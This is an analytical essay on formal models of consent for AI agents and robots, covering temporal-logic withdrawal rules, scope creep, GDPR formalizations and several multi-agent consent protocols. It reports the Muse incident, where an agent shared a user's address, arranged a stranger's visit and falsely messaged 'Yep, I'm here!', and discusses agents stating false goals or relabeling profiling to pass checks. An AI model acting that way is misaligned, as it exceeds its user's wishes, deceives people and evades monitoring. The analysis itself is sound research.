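The tuple is much more informative than a single *yes*, but it has no entry for an action's purpose or recipients, apart from the flag P. Dana could use its six parts to let her assistant send her records this week, but she could not specify that they go only to Northway and only for a quote unless the developer wrote those limits into the description of the action.

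To measure how far a chain has strayed, Haklidir compares the original scope S₀ with C_n, the set of permissions in effect after *n* delegations. Each member of these sets is a combination of an action, a place and a time. The scope-creep ratio is

1 − |C_n ∩ S₀| / |C_n|,

which is the share of the final permissions that lie outside the original consent. If the bedside robot operates with 20 permissions and the patient authorized 15 of them, the ratio is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. For this to work, C_n has to be what the last robot treats as permitted. Haklidir introduces the first delegated consent as a subset of S₀, and for any subset the ratio is zero. The ratio also counts all permissions equally, so a robot with 99 authorized permissions to tidy things and one unauthorized permission to give an injection would score only 0.01.

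A separate risk score decides when the system should ask the patient again. It adds four terms, each between 0 and 1 and multiplied by a weight. For giving the patient oral medication, Haklidir's worked example is:

| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How irreversible the action is | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
| Time since consent (3 of at most 8 hours) | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Length of the chain (3 of at most 5) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.120 |
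| How ambiguous "daily care" is | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| **Total** | | | **0.495** |

The threshold in the example is 0.45, so the system asks for consent again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215 and goes ahead.

These weights are illustrative and untested, and Haklidir says that setting them and the threshold will require empirical work. Changing either can change whether the robot asks. If the developer moved 0.2 of the weight from irreversibility to ambiguity, the medication would score 0.435 and the robot would give it without asking. With the original weights, the medication would score 0.445 if the patient had consented one hour before instead of three, and the robot would also not ask.

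Adding the terms together is also a problem, because a recent consent can offset a vague one. Whether the patient agreed to take medication from a robot doesn't depend on how recently they agreed to something else. Haklidir's framework avoids this with stricter checks. It requires new consent for irreversible actions, such as a surgical incision, whatever the score. In the medication example, it also detects that giving medication is not an authorized action, which is enough to stop the robot without the score. The score would be more useful for actions within the recorded scope that the patient might no longer expect.

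### Permitted actions outside the task

An agent can stay within its technical permissions and still do something its user never wanted. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve out of fatigue.

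Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review them, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either other method. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them at the time.

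A person may approve a step that goes beyond the original task. If they understood the extra step and agreed to it, they consented to it, since people can widen a task as it goes along. But they may have approved it without noticing that it went beyond the task, and a log that stores only "approved" doesn't show which happened.

In a widely reported case from September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, asked Meta's AI agent, Muse, to handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). Muse agreed a deal with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there.

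A few days after the event, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was still unclear whether Muse had ignored its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. A later EconoTimes article, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), supports the second possibility, though EconoTimes is a minor outlet and the details need some caution. It reports that Robb had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He later learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit.

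A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". This can be true even if Robb never consented to the visit. On the intention view, he did not consent, because he meant to let Muse answer questions. On Dougherty's view, the answer depends largely on the wording of the permission prompt and how people would ordinarily understand it. Robb had supplied the address for pickups, which is some evidence that he was willing to have Muse share it at some point, but much weaker evidence that he would let a stranger come at a time he had not agreed to. Robb says Meta plans to make the prompt clearer, which suggests that the old wording was poor evidence of what users meant.

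G(send → O yes) would have been true throughout, since "Allow Always" came before every message. A developer could have given Muse separate permissions for answering questions, accepting offers, sharing the address and arranging visits. That would have prevented this misunderstanding but required more prompts. It would also have depended on someone anticipating that these acts were different.

### A formula for withdrawal

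Temporal logic handles withdrawal best of the five validity conditions, because withdrawal is an event and what matters is when it happened. The rule for any kind of consent refers to three steps: *grant*, when a person consents; *withdraw*, when they end the consent; and *act*, when the agent does what the consent permits.

The original rule, G(act → O grant), has no place for withdrawal. Once *grant* has been true, O grant remains true for ever. An obvious repair is to forbid acting after any withdrawal:

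G(act → (O grant ∧ ¬O withdraw)).

This is too strict. If Dana withdraws on Monday and consents again on Tuesday, the agent could still never act for her. The rule has to compare the latest grant with the latest withdrawal, which the operator S, "since", makes possible. The formula φ S ψ is true at step *i* if ψ was true at some step *j* ≤ *i* and φ has been true at every step after *j*, up to and including *i*. With ¬withdraw in place of φ and *grant* in place of ψ, the rule becomes

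G(act → (¬withdraw S grant)).

Whenever the agent acts, the person has consented and has not withdrawn since. Suppose Dana consents, withdraws and later consents again, and the agent acts after each of these events:

⟨{grant}, {act}, {withdraw}, {act}, {grant}, {act}⟩.

| Step | Event | O grant | ¬withdraw S grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grant | true | true | |
| 2 | act | true | true | permitted |
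| 3 | withdraw | true | false | |
| 4 | act | true | false | violation |
| 5 | grant | true | true | |
| 6 | act | true | true | permitted |

The new rule fails on this trace because of step 4. The original rule is satisfied, and the over-strict one also forbids step 6.

To enforce the rule, the agent's software needs to store only one true-or-false value, which a grant switches on and a withdrawal switches off. At each step, ¬withdraw S grant is true if *grant* is true now, or if the formula was true one step earlier and *withdraw* is false now.

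If a grant and a withdrawal fall in the same step, the grant takes precedence, because φ only has to be true after step *j*. A cautious developer can reverse this by writing ¬withdraw S (grant ∧ ¬withdraw). Each recipient and purpose needs its own *grant* and *withdraw*, so that Dana can stop the marketing and keep the quote. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so a developer can require that the grant be no more than 30 days old. That would stop the assistant from using a single tap as permission to send Dana's file forty times over ten years.

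Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions and found that the proposals largely overlook how users could change a permission later. The five commercial agents they examined do let users change permissions.

### Which data a withdrawal reaches

The formula prevents new acts without undoing earlier ones. Ebrahim Bagheri, an information scientist whom Sataua quotes, says that a user can withdraw an agent's access to a credit card account, but there is "no taking back" the transactions it has already read. Someone then has to decide what the recipient may do with the information it already holds.

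Robol, Breaux and colleagues (2022), in *Consent verification monitoring*, distinguish when a company collects data from when it uses them. A retroactive grant lets the company use data it collected before the grant, while a non-retroactive grant covers only data it collects afterwards. A retroactive withdrawal ends the use of all data, including data the company already holds. A non-retroactive withdrawal applies only to data collected afterwards, so the company may keep using what it collected while the consent was in force.

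Suppose Northway runs a fitness scheme and has received monthly step counts from Dana's watch since January. In March, Dana agrees that Northway may also use the counts to set the price of her insurance, and in June she may or may not withdraw that consent. Each of the six combinations determines which months' counts Northway may use for pricing in August.

| Grant in March | Withdrawal in June | February | April | July |
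|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-retroactive | None | no | yes | yes |
| Non-retroactive | Non-retroactive | no | yes | no |
| Non-retroactive | Retroactive | no | no | no |
| Retroactive | None | yes | yes | yes |
| Retroactive | Non-retroactive | yes | yes | no |
| Retroactive | Retroactive | no | no | no |

"Retroactive" here describes which data a consent covers. It does not mean that consent can excuse something wrong done before it was given. If Northway had used the February counts for pricing in February, Dana's agreement in March would not have made that earlier use permissible.

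The since-formula corresponds to the last row, because it asks only whether consent is in force when Northway uses the data. For the second row, the rule has to look back to the moment of collection. Where *use_d* and *collect_d* refer to a particular item of data *d*, a developer can write

G(use_d → O(collect_d ∧ (¬withdraw S grant))).

Northway may then use an item if consent was in force when it collected that item, even if Dana has withdrawn since.

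Robol and colleagues read the GDPR as permitting retroactive grants and non-retroactive withdrawals, so that a company may keep using what it collected before a withdrawal. Their reading of withdrawals is doubtful. Under the GDPR, a withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but this rule covers only what the company has already done with the data. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board says that the company must stop the processing after a withdrawal, and should delete the data if it has no other legal basis for keeping them. On that reading, a developer who implemented the second row of the table as the apparent legal minimum would break the law every time Northway reused a step count collected before a withdrawal.

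Even experts can get the order of events wrong when they translate law into logic. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, examined DAPRECO, a set of more than 900 formulas by Robaldo and colleagues that covers most of the GDPR. One formula represents the duty of a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. Reduced to its timing, the formula was

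G((process ∧ grant) → can_show).

This imposes the duty only if the person consents at the very step at which the company processes the data. If Dana consents on Monday and Northway processes her data on Tuesday, *process* and *grant* are never true together. The formula is then satisfied even if Northway has kept no evidence of her consent. Hublet and colleagues corrected the formula by adding "once":

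G((process ∧ O grant) → can_show).

Northway now has to be able to show the consent on Tuesday. Legal experts had reviewed the original version of this provision and missed the mistake. Hublet and colleagues suggest that nobody had documented exactly what the terms in the formulas meant, and that the original way of representing time was too complicated. Hublet's group had to reconstruct part of the original logic's meaning before translating it, so Robaldo and colleagues might dispute how much of the error was their own.

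The corrected formula still misses the case where Northway claims to rely on consent that Dana never gave, which is presumably when being able to demonstrate consent matters most. O grant is false in that case, so the formula requires nothing, and some other rule has to forbid the processing.

Hublet and colleagues also use a simpler rule to introduce their method. Under this rule, an app may use someone's data for a purpose only if that person has at some point consented to the app's using their data for that purpose. The rule handles purposes and recipients well but has no clause for withdrawal. It also doesn't specify which data the consent covered, so agreeing to advertising based on a birthday would permit advertising based on a medical history. The rule is only an illustration, but a developer who copied it would end up with the same gaps.

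### Withdrawals that never reach the log

The rule G(act → (¬withdraw S grant)) protects Dana only if *withdraw* becomes true when she withdraws. But the assistant checks a different proposition, *heard*, which becomes true when a withdrawal reaches its log. When Dana withdrew by calling the help line, *withdraw* became true but *heard* did not, so the assistant followed its rule and sent her records without her consent.

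A delegate adds delay. Suppose the assistant has passed the job to a broker's agent. Dana withdraws at 10:00:00 and the assistant immediately sends a message to stop. The broker's agent sends her file at 10:00:03, and the message arrives at 10:00:05. The two orders of events are:

In the broker's log: ⟨{grant}, {act}, {withdraw}⟩

As they happened: ⟨{grant}, {withdraw}, {act}⟩

The first satisfies the formula and the second violates it. The broker's log contains no errors, since it correctly records when each message arrived.

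The broker's agent could check with the assistant immediately before it acts. This shortens the gap but does not remove it, because Dana could withdraw while the reply is on its way. Another option is a permission that expires after, say, one second unless the assistant renews it. The broker's agent could then act for only about a second after the last renewal. But it would have to stop whenever it lost its connection, which is harmless when it is handling a file but could be dangerous for a robot halfway through lifting a patient. Haklidir's framework does not yet model withdrawal, and he describes getting a stop signal through a chain of robots in time as an open engineering problem.

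Sometimes people don't withdraw consent because someone has made it too difficult. If Dana could agree with one tap but has to find a setting five menus deep to withdraw, she may give up. Under the formula, her silence counts as continuing consent, so hiding the setting keeps the consent in force. The GDPR requires companies to make withdrawing as easy as consenting. A developer can partly check this by counting the steps each takes, or by looking for people who open the relevant page several times and leave without finishing, though the second check misses people who never find the page.

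Circumstances can also change without anyone saying anything. Suppose that after Dana taps yes, her employer buys Northway. She would not want her employer to own a company that holds her medical history, but she hasn't heard the news, so she hasn't withdrawn her consent. Under the formula, her consent is still in force.

It seems better to treat the purchase as a question of scope than to say that consent lapses whenever the person would have withdrawn it if they had known. That rule would make every permission depend on a guess about Dana's reactions, and an agent allowed to guess when she would refuse may start guessing at her consent too. She agreed to give her file to an independent insurer, and on either view of scope there is a good case that this does not include a company her employer owns. The assistant should therefore ask her again.

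A time limit is a poor substitute for noticing such changes, because nothing relevant may change in a year and everything may change in an hour. The developer can list important events in advance and end the consent when one occurs:

G(act → (¬(withdraw ∨ new_owner) S grant)).

This works for the changes on the list if the assistant finds out about them. Nobody can list every change that would matter to Dana, and asking her to reconfirm often would cause approval fatigue.

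### Consent during sleep

Suppose Dana taps yes at 11 p.m. and goes to bed, and the assistant sends her records at 3 a.m. Falling asleep does not withdraw her consent, so the formula permits the assistant to send them. This seems right, because she needed capacity only when she tapped yes, just as a surgical patient needs it only when agreeing to the operation, before the anaesthetic. It also fits the mental-state account, as long as the state that constitutes consent can last through sleep, as intentions do. Someone who plans to fly on Friday still intends to while asleep.

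Canadian law takes a different position on sexual activity. In *R v J.A.*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2011, a woman had agreed to let her partner choke her until she lost consciousness, and he performed sexual acts on her before she came round. The court held by six to three that a person cannot consent in advance to sexual activity that takes place while they are unconscious. The majority read the Criminal Code as requiring a conscious mind throughout, so that the person can withdraw at any moment. In the notation used here, the court's rule is

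G(act → (conscious ∧ (¬withdraw S grant))).

The three dissenting judges objected that this overrides a competent adult's choice and would make it a crime to kiss a sleeping partner.

The majority's reasoning would also apply to surgery, since an anaesthetized patient cannot withdraw consent either. The ruling does not cover surgery, because the statutory definition it interprets applies only to sexual offences. Practical differences could also justify treating the two cases differently. A surgeon usually cannot wait until the patient wakes up, and other people are in the operating theatre. The partner in *J.A.* could have waited, and while the woman was unconscious, nobody else was there to notice if he went beyond what she had agreed to.

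This problem is less of a concern for Dana's assistant, because she can read exactly what it sent when she wakes up. But if Northway's system also requests her psychiatric notes at three in the morning, her tap from the evening before does not cover them, and the assistant has to wait until she is awake to ask her.

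## Formal models of consent between agents

In the rule G(act → (¬withdraw S grant)), a grant is one event in a log, and the developer decides in advance what follows from it. Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems instead treat consent as an act that changes the rules. These systems are groups of interacting agents, human or software, with norms such as prohibitions, permissions and commitments that the agents can look up, reason about and change while the system runs.

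Singh gives the example of a software agent trying to post a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Suppose one norm prohibits posting pictures of people who have not agreed. The agent consults the norms, finds that only Alice has agreed, and asks the others. If they agree, the system stores a new permission and the agent may post the picture. The agent could still post it without their consent, but the system would then register a violation, which might lead to a sanction. The safeguards described earlier, by contrast, block a forbidden tool call before it happens.

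### A duty and its waiver in symbols

In Hohfeld's scheme, Betty's consent ends a duty that Alice owes her. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, use a logic that can express this with three operators:

- O(a→b) φ means that agent *a* owes agent *b* a duty to make φ true.
- E_a φ means that *a* sees to it that φ.
- ◇φ means that φ is possible.

Let *a* be the assistant, *d* Dana, and *sent* the statement that Northway has her records. Before she consents, the assistant owes her a duty not to send them:

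O(a→d) ¬E_a sent.

Markovich and colleagues write ◇E_a O(b→a) E_b φ for *a*'s power to impose a duty on *b*. Consent is the power to lift a duty, and the same operators can express it:

◇E_d ¬O(a→d) ¬E_a sent.

In words, Dana can see to it that the assistant no longer owes her a duty not to send the records. Without the ◇, the formula means that she has done so.

The arrow matters because Dana can only waive what others owe to her. If her file includes a genetic test that reveals her sister's risk of cancer, the assistant may owe the sister a duty as well, O(a→s) ¬E_a sent, and Dana's waiver leaves that duty in place. Nobody else can waive Dana's claim for her, either. For every agent *b* other than Dana,

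¬◇E_b ¬O(a→d) ¬E_a sent.

This notation has no way to describe a waiver that fails. In the logic, E_d φ implies φ, so whatever Dana sees to is the case. Suppose her employer, *e*, makes her lift the duty:

E_e E_d ¬O(a→d) ¬E_a sent.

Applying the implication twice gives ¬O(a→d) ¬E_a sent, so the coerced consent has lifted the duty. Anyone who thinks coercion invalidates consent has to say that the formula is false and the employer only made Dana tap a button. The logic does not determine which taps lift a duty, so the modeller has to stipulate that, as with the proposition *valid_consent*.

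### Singh's nine criteria

Singh's 2022 proposal sets out nine criteria that a yes must meet before it permits anything, and sorts them into three groups using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. For Habermas, anyone who communicates makes an objective claim about what is true, a subjective claim about their own beliefs and intentions, and a practical claim that their action is justified in its social setting.

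| Validity | Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | Others can observe the consent |
| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces the consenter |
| Subjective | Truth | The consenter's beliefs are true and include the relevant facts |
| Subjective | Capacity | The consenter is mentally fit |
| Subjective | Cognition | The consenter has the appropriate beliefs and intentions |
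| Subjective | Attention | The consenter is using their mental faculties |
| Practical | Statutes | The consenter meets legal requirements, such as a minimum age |
| Practical | Power | The recipient does not subjugate the consenter |
| Practical | Honesty | The recipient does not mislead the consenter |

Consent can fail the criterion of truth even when the recipient is honest, as it does if Dana misreads an accurate prompt. The "objective" criteria include free will, so they are not all easy to observe.

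Singh hopes the grouping will reconcile the mental-state and communicative accounts of consent, since it treats consent objectively as a social act that gives the recipient a power and subjectively as an intention. But he gives no rule for combining the three kinds of validity. If Dana taps the wrong button, her consent is visible and free but unintended, and the developer still has to decide whether the assistant may send the file. The table also covers only the moment of consenting, so it has no criterion for scope or withdrawal.

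Agents also need to consent to the norms of any system they join. Singh recalls the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's criticism of John Locke, who based a government's authority on consent but counted living in a country as tacit consent. This makes the consent empty, because people who agree and people who don't are governed in the same way. A platform that treats continued use as agreement to its new terms is open to the same criticism.

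The paper, which Singh presented as a "Blue Sky" talk at an AI conference, proposes a research agenda but no algorithms. Its open problems include how to verify that an agent asks for consent when it should, and how the agent can obtain explicit consent without being tedious.

### What a robot waiter has to recognize

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, had earlier proposed a similar agenda for robots. They start from the law of intentional torts, which are civil wrongs such as battery and trespass, and distinguish several kinds of consent:

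- **Actual consent.** The person is willing. A diner holds out a glass and asks the waiter to fill it with water.
- **Apparent consent.** The person is unwilling, but the other party reasonably believes otherwise. Someone ends a meeting by shaking hands with a colleague who, unknown to them, objects to being touched.
- **Presumed consent.** The person has not consented but would if asked. A passer-by pushes a child out of the way of a car.
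- **Constructive consent.** The law permits the act even over the person's objection. A police officer makes a driver wait while others clear an accident.

They add reluctant consent, as when a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back a past trauma. Her silence may protect the driver legally, but if he notices her distress, he should offer another route.

Of these, presumed consent seems the most dangerous for an assistant that knows Dana well. If it can predict with 95 per cent confidence that she would say yes, it may not ask. Sarathy and colleagues note that presumed consent needs a further justification, for example that the contact was minor and customary. That justification covers tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions, but not sending someone's health records, however accurate the prediction that they would agree.

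Sarathy and colleagues list the signals a robot waiter would have to tell apart when it offers more wine. A diner can accept, refuse, take back an earlier yes, or set a condition, such as a particular Malbec. The diner can also hold out a palm and say "not yet", which neither permits the refill nor rules it out for the evening. A single true-or-false entry for consent cannot represent this answer. Sarathy and colleagues say the robot must also judge whether a diner has the capacity to consent. They suggest design requirements for such a robot but do not build one.

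### A consent with five parts

Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, go further and supply definitions and algorithms. In their model, every resource, such as a photograph, has one owner, and a stored set of norms, L, can prohibit everyone else from using it. An action is a pair ⟨p, r⟩, where *p* is the set of facts that the action makes true and *r* is the resource it affects. An agent that wants to act on someone else's resource needs a consent, which is a tuple of five parts:

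⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩.

- G is the giver.
- R is the receiver.
- N is the set of norms that the two agree on.
- g is the goal that the receiver states.
- t is the action.

In this example, G is Dana, R is the assistant, the goal g is *quote*, and t is ⟨{sent}, records⟩. The stated goal is a useful addition because Haklidir's tuple for consent along a chain of robots had no entry for a purpose.

N usually contains an authorization and a commitment. Dana's authorization is

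⟨Dana, assistant, c, ⟨{sent}, records⟩⟩,

which permits the assistant to send the records while the condition *c* holds. This condition has two parts, one that activates the authorization and one that ends it. It could be *asked* ∧ ¬*month_over*, so that the permission starts when the assistant has asked and stops at the end of the month. The commitment is

⟨assistant, Dana, sent, quote⟩,

by which the assistant undertakes that if it sends the records, Dana will get a quote. The two can agree on further norms, such as a prohibition on using the records for any other goal.

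Each consent is in one of seven states.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | The two sides are still discussing the norms |
| Deferred | They could not agree |
| Active | They have agreed, and the norms are in force |
| Unrealised | The authorization expired before the receiver acted |
| Renegotiate | One side has withdrawn |
| Honoured | The receiver has fulfilled all the norms |
| Violated | The receiver has broken at least one norm |

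All the states except Negotiating and Active are final. Four algorithms move a consent through them:

1. Algorithm 1 finds out whom to ask. It looks up the owner of the resource, and if the agent is the owner or already has an authorization for the action, there is no need to ask anyone.
2. Algorithm 2 creates a consent in the Negotiating state and calls a function named *negotiate*. If the function returns "success", the consent becomes Active. Otherwise it becomes Deferred.
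3. Algorithm 3 combines the first two. The agent finds the owner, chooses a goal to state, and asks. If the consent becomes Active, the algorithm adds the agreed norms to L.
4. Algorithm 4 monitors the active consents and updates their states.

### Tagging faces in photographs

Apeiron and colleagues illustrate the model with a real incident. Facebook used to suggest who appeared in its users' photos, and in doing so it allegedly stored facial biometric data without consent, contrary to an Illinois law. In the model, a user who uploads a photo authorizes Facebook to scan it for as long as the user's account exists, and Facebook commits to suggesting a tag. Storing biometric data is a separate action on the photo that nothing in N authorizes, so the prohibition in L still applies.

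This improves on a log that contains only *yes*, because a Facebook agent that ran Algorithm 1 before storing the data would have found that it had to ask. The later monitoring is weaker, because Algorithm 4 checks only the norms in N, not the rest of L. If Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and also stores the face data, it has still stayed within its authorization and kept its commitment, so the algorithm would label the consent Honoured. To avoid this, a developer can monitor L separately or add the prohibition on storing to N.

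The commitment also needs a deadline. Apeiron and colleagues count it as broken in any state where Facebook has scanned the photo but has not suggested a tag. If Algorithm 4 runs in the half second between the scan and the suggestion, the consent becomes Violated permanently. Under this rule, Dana's assistant would break its commitment as soon as it sent her records, because no insurer produces a quote instantly.

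### The five Danas in the model

The model gives the following results for the five versions of Dana's story.

| What is wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| The prompt omits that Northway keeps the file | Active |
| Dana is sedated | Active |
| Her employer has threatened her | Active |
| A partner firm also receives the file | The model identifies an unauthorized action |
| Dana has withdrawn by telephone | Renegotiate, if her call changes the state that the algorithm checks |

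In the first three cases, the consent becomes Active because *negotiate* returns "success". Apeiron and colleagues deliberately leave this function undefined so that it can stand for anything from a conversation to a request on a web page. But if *negotiate* is a button, it returns "success" whether Dana is sedated or alert, and nothing later in the model checks whether she was informed, competent or free.

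The model offers the uninformed Dana some protection. If the developer defines keeping the file as a separate action, as Apeiron and colleagues do with face data, L still prohibits Northway from keeping it, because Dana never authorized that. But the model counts sending the file as permitted, even though Dana agreed to it without knowing a fact she would have wanted to know.

Adding ¬*sedated* to the condition *c* would test Dana's capacity at the wrong time, because *c* has to hold when the assistant acts, but Dana needs capacity when she says yes. If she taps the button under sedation at noon and the assistant sends the file at six, when she is alert, *c* is true and the sending counts as authorized. If she agrees while alert and is then sedated for surgery, the assistant may not send anything until the sedation wears off. The developer would need a different proposition that records whether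 she was sedated when she tapped the button.

Her employer is also hard to represent, because the tuple has entries for a giver and a receiver, and he is neither. Apeiron and colleagues mention that threats can diminish autonomy, but none of their algorithms checks for them.

The model handles the partner firm case best because it identifies actions by their effects. Dana authorized ⟨{sent}, records⟩. A transmission that also reaches the partner is a different action, ⟨{sent, shared}, records⟩, so under Algorithm 1 the assistant has to ask Dana. This works only if the assistant knows about the second effect.

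The model handles purposes less well. Apeiron and colleagues say that each consent should be specific to one goal, but the authorization has no entry for a goal, and Algorithm 1 checks only whether the action is authorized. Suppose Dana has agreed that the assistant may send her records to Northway for a quote, and before it does so, another part of the program tries to send the same records there for a marketing offer. Algorithm 1 finds the existing authorization, so the program does not ask her. An explicit prohibition in N could prevent this if someone thought to include it.

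Withdrawal depends on a proposition called *stated_withdrawal*. In one of Apeiron and colleagues' examples, it becomes true when a Facebook user changes a setting. The proposition would presumably also become true when Dana speaks to the clerk, if the state includes everything that happens in the company. If the program instead fills in the state from the assistant's own log, her call doesn't change the proposition.

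### Saying one goal and having another

In Algorithm 3, a function called *determineStatedGoal* takes the receiver's real goal and returns the goal that the receiver will announce, which may be different. Apeiron and colleagues include the function because agents do not always disclose what they want, and they claim that their model can identify insincere consent and deception.

Suppose the receiver is now an agent that belongs to Northway. It tells Dana it wants her records for a quote, but its real goal is to find customers for a diet programme. The consent tuple stores only the stated goal, so the monitoring algorithm has no access to the real one and bases its verdict only on whether the quote arrives.

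| | Dana gets a quote | Dana gets no quote |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted to give her a quote | Honoured | Violated |
| The agent wanted to find customers | Honoured | Violated |

The two rows are identical. The model can detect a broken promise, but an honest agent also breaks its promise if its server crashes, and a dishonest agent can keep one that takes little effort. Using the records for the diet programme would count as a violation only if the model treated that use as a separate action that Dana had not authorized.

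Apeiron and colleagues use the term "insincere consent" for cases where the giver says yes without inwardly agreeing. Their tuple has no entry for the giver's state of mind, so the model cannot identify these cases either. They say they follow the hybrid view, on which consent requires both a mental act and a behavioural one, but their first design requirement treats the behaviour as sufficient. They have a good practical reason for disregarding insincerity in the rules, since neither the other party nor an outside judge could verify that an unspoken change of mind had ended a consent.

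The algorithms contain both a real goal and a stated goal, so an analyst who knew both could describe the deception precisely. The correct claim is therefore the weaker one that deception by the receiver is expressible in the model but not observable by its monitor.

### When the algorithm checks for withdrawal

Algorithm 4 asks four questions about each active consent and stops at the first yes:

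1. Has the authorization expired without the receiver acting? (Unrealised)
2. Has the receiver broken a norm? (Violated)
3. Has the receiver fulfilled all the norms? (Honoured)
4. Has anyone withdrawn? (Renegotiate)

Suppose Dana withdraws at 10:00, the assistant sends her records at 10:01 and the quote arrives at 10:02. The label depends on when the algorithm first runs after her withdrawal.

| First run | Facts true at that time | Label |
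|---|---|---|
| 10:00:30 | withdrawn | Renegotiate |
| 10:01:30 | withdrawn, sent | Violated |
| 10:02:30 | withdrawn, sent, quote | Honoured |

The first label is right. The algorithm also removes the consent from L, so the assistant would need to ask again before sending anything. The second label is right by accident. The algorithm assigned it because the quote was missing, and would have done so even if Dana had never withdrawn her consent. The third is badly wrong, because the assistant sent her records a minute after she told it not to.

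Moving the fourth question to the top would not solve the problem. All three rows would then read Renegotiate, which hides the fact that the assistant acted too late. Either side can withdraw in this model, so a receiver that has broken a promise could also withdraw to replace the label Violated with a milder one, which the existing order prevents.

The main problem is that the algorithm checks only what is true now. If the assistant had sent the file lawfully at 9:58, received the quote at 9:59 and heard from Dana at 10:00, the facts would still be *withdrawn*, *sent* and *quote*. By the argument about identical traces, no test of those three facts can distinguish this history from the one in which the assistant sent the file too late. The developer could run the algorithm immediately before every action, or record the order of events and use ¬withdraw S grant, which identifies the late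 sending no matter when someone checks.

Apeiron and colleagues say the main gaps in their work are that the model has not been built into a working system or tested with users. A Utrecht master's thesis, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, has since simulated the model with agents that share resources, have one of three personas and vary in how sensitive they are to consent. The thesis also reports that large language models can take in the model and reason about it, but its abstract gives no results for the simulations. Simulations like these can measure whether agents that follow the rules take fewer things without permission. They are less useful for studying whether consent is valid, because the programmer decides what it means for a simulated agent to agree.

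### A response to every clause

Kadaboina (2026) proposes a much more detailed record of agreement in *Anumati*, named after a Sanskrit word for consent. Kadaboina had once built a system for a consumer technology company to prove which version of its terms each user had accepted, but the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. Software agents can read a whole policy, so *Anumati* requires them to respond to all of it.

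The protocol applies when one agent wants to use another's service. The service publishes its policy as a list of separate clauses. Before its first request, the calling agent must record whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. The service rejects any record that skips a clause. If the agent disputes a clause, the service blocks the functions that clause governs and leaves the others available. Before each later request, the agent also logs which clause it consulted, what it decided and why.

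In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a policy with three prohibitions, including one on combining people's data to profile their behaviour. The protocol then blocked a request the agent had marked as behavioural profiling and allowed one marked as statistical analysis. Because the calling agent supplies these descriptions, it could presumably have got profiling through by describing it as statistics. Kadaboina assumes good faith and leaves most attacks of this kind to later work.

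This would help with the omission in Dana's prompt. If Northway's policy has a clause about keeping files for ten years, her assistant cannot accept the policy without a log entry for that clause. But the assistant, not Dana, reads the clause. Kadaboina notes that under a uniform act on electronic transactions in the United States, contracts made by an electronic agent bind the person it acts for, even if that person is unaware of them. The log could therefore contain careful responses to fifty clauses that bind Dana but that she has never seen. *Anumati* was designed for agents accepting terms of service, so this is more a limit on using it for informed consent than a fault in the protocol.

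The entry *understood: true* is also only the agent's own report. Kadaboina describes understanding as "verified" in one table, but concedes in the discussion that agents attest to it themselves. He replies that a false entry is still valuable, because an agent that acknowledged a prohibition and then broke it has left evidence of bad faith. That evidence may help Dana in court, but it comes too late to keep her file private. Even honest agents can be unreliable, because a language model can interpret the same clause differently on two runs. Kadaboina recommends a deterministic method for real deployments.

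The record includes a fingerprint of the calling agent's model, tools and settings. If any of these changes, the agent has to reassess every clause, because the changed system may interpret the policy differently from the one that agreed. This feature would be worth adapting for people. An assistant could treat Dana's recovery from sedation as a similar change and ask her again.

Kadaboina checked nine properties of the protocol with a model checker, for cases with up to three policy changes, and found no violations. According to the first property, no request occurs unless at least one record in the history is a full or conditional acceptance. This has the same form as the original consent rule:

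G(request → O accept).

The protocol never deletes records, so once an agent has accepted a policy, the first property always holds from then on, even if the agent rejects the next version. The service is supposed to check the current record, which should stop the requests after a rejection, but the property would hold even if the service skipped this check.

### When several people have a stake

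Apeiron and colleagues assume that each resource has one owner. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent acting for several people needs some form of group consent, and that its actions can affect bystanders who have never dealt with it. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, gives a rule for decisions that affect many people. Each affected person *i* has a stake *s_i*, and *consent_i* is 1 if that person has agreed and 0 if not. A decision is authorized at a threshold θ if

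Σ s_i · consent_i ≥ θ · Σ s_i.

The axiom sets θ to 1, so everyone with a stake must agree. Farzulla allows lower thresholds for institutions that cannot wait for unanimity, but insists that these are relaxations of the axiom.

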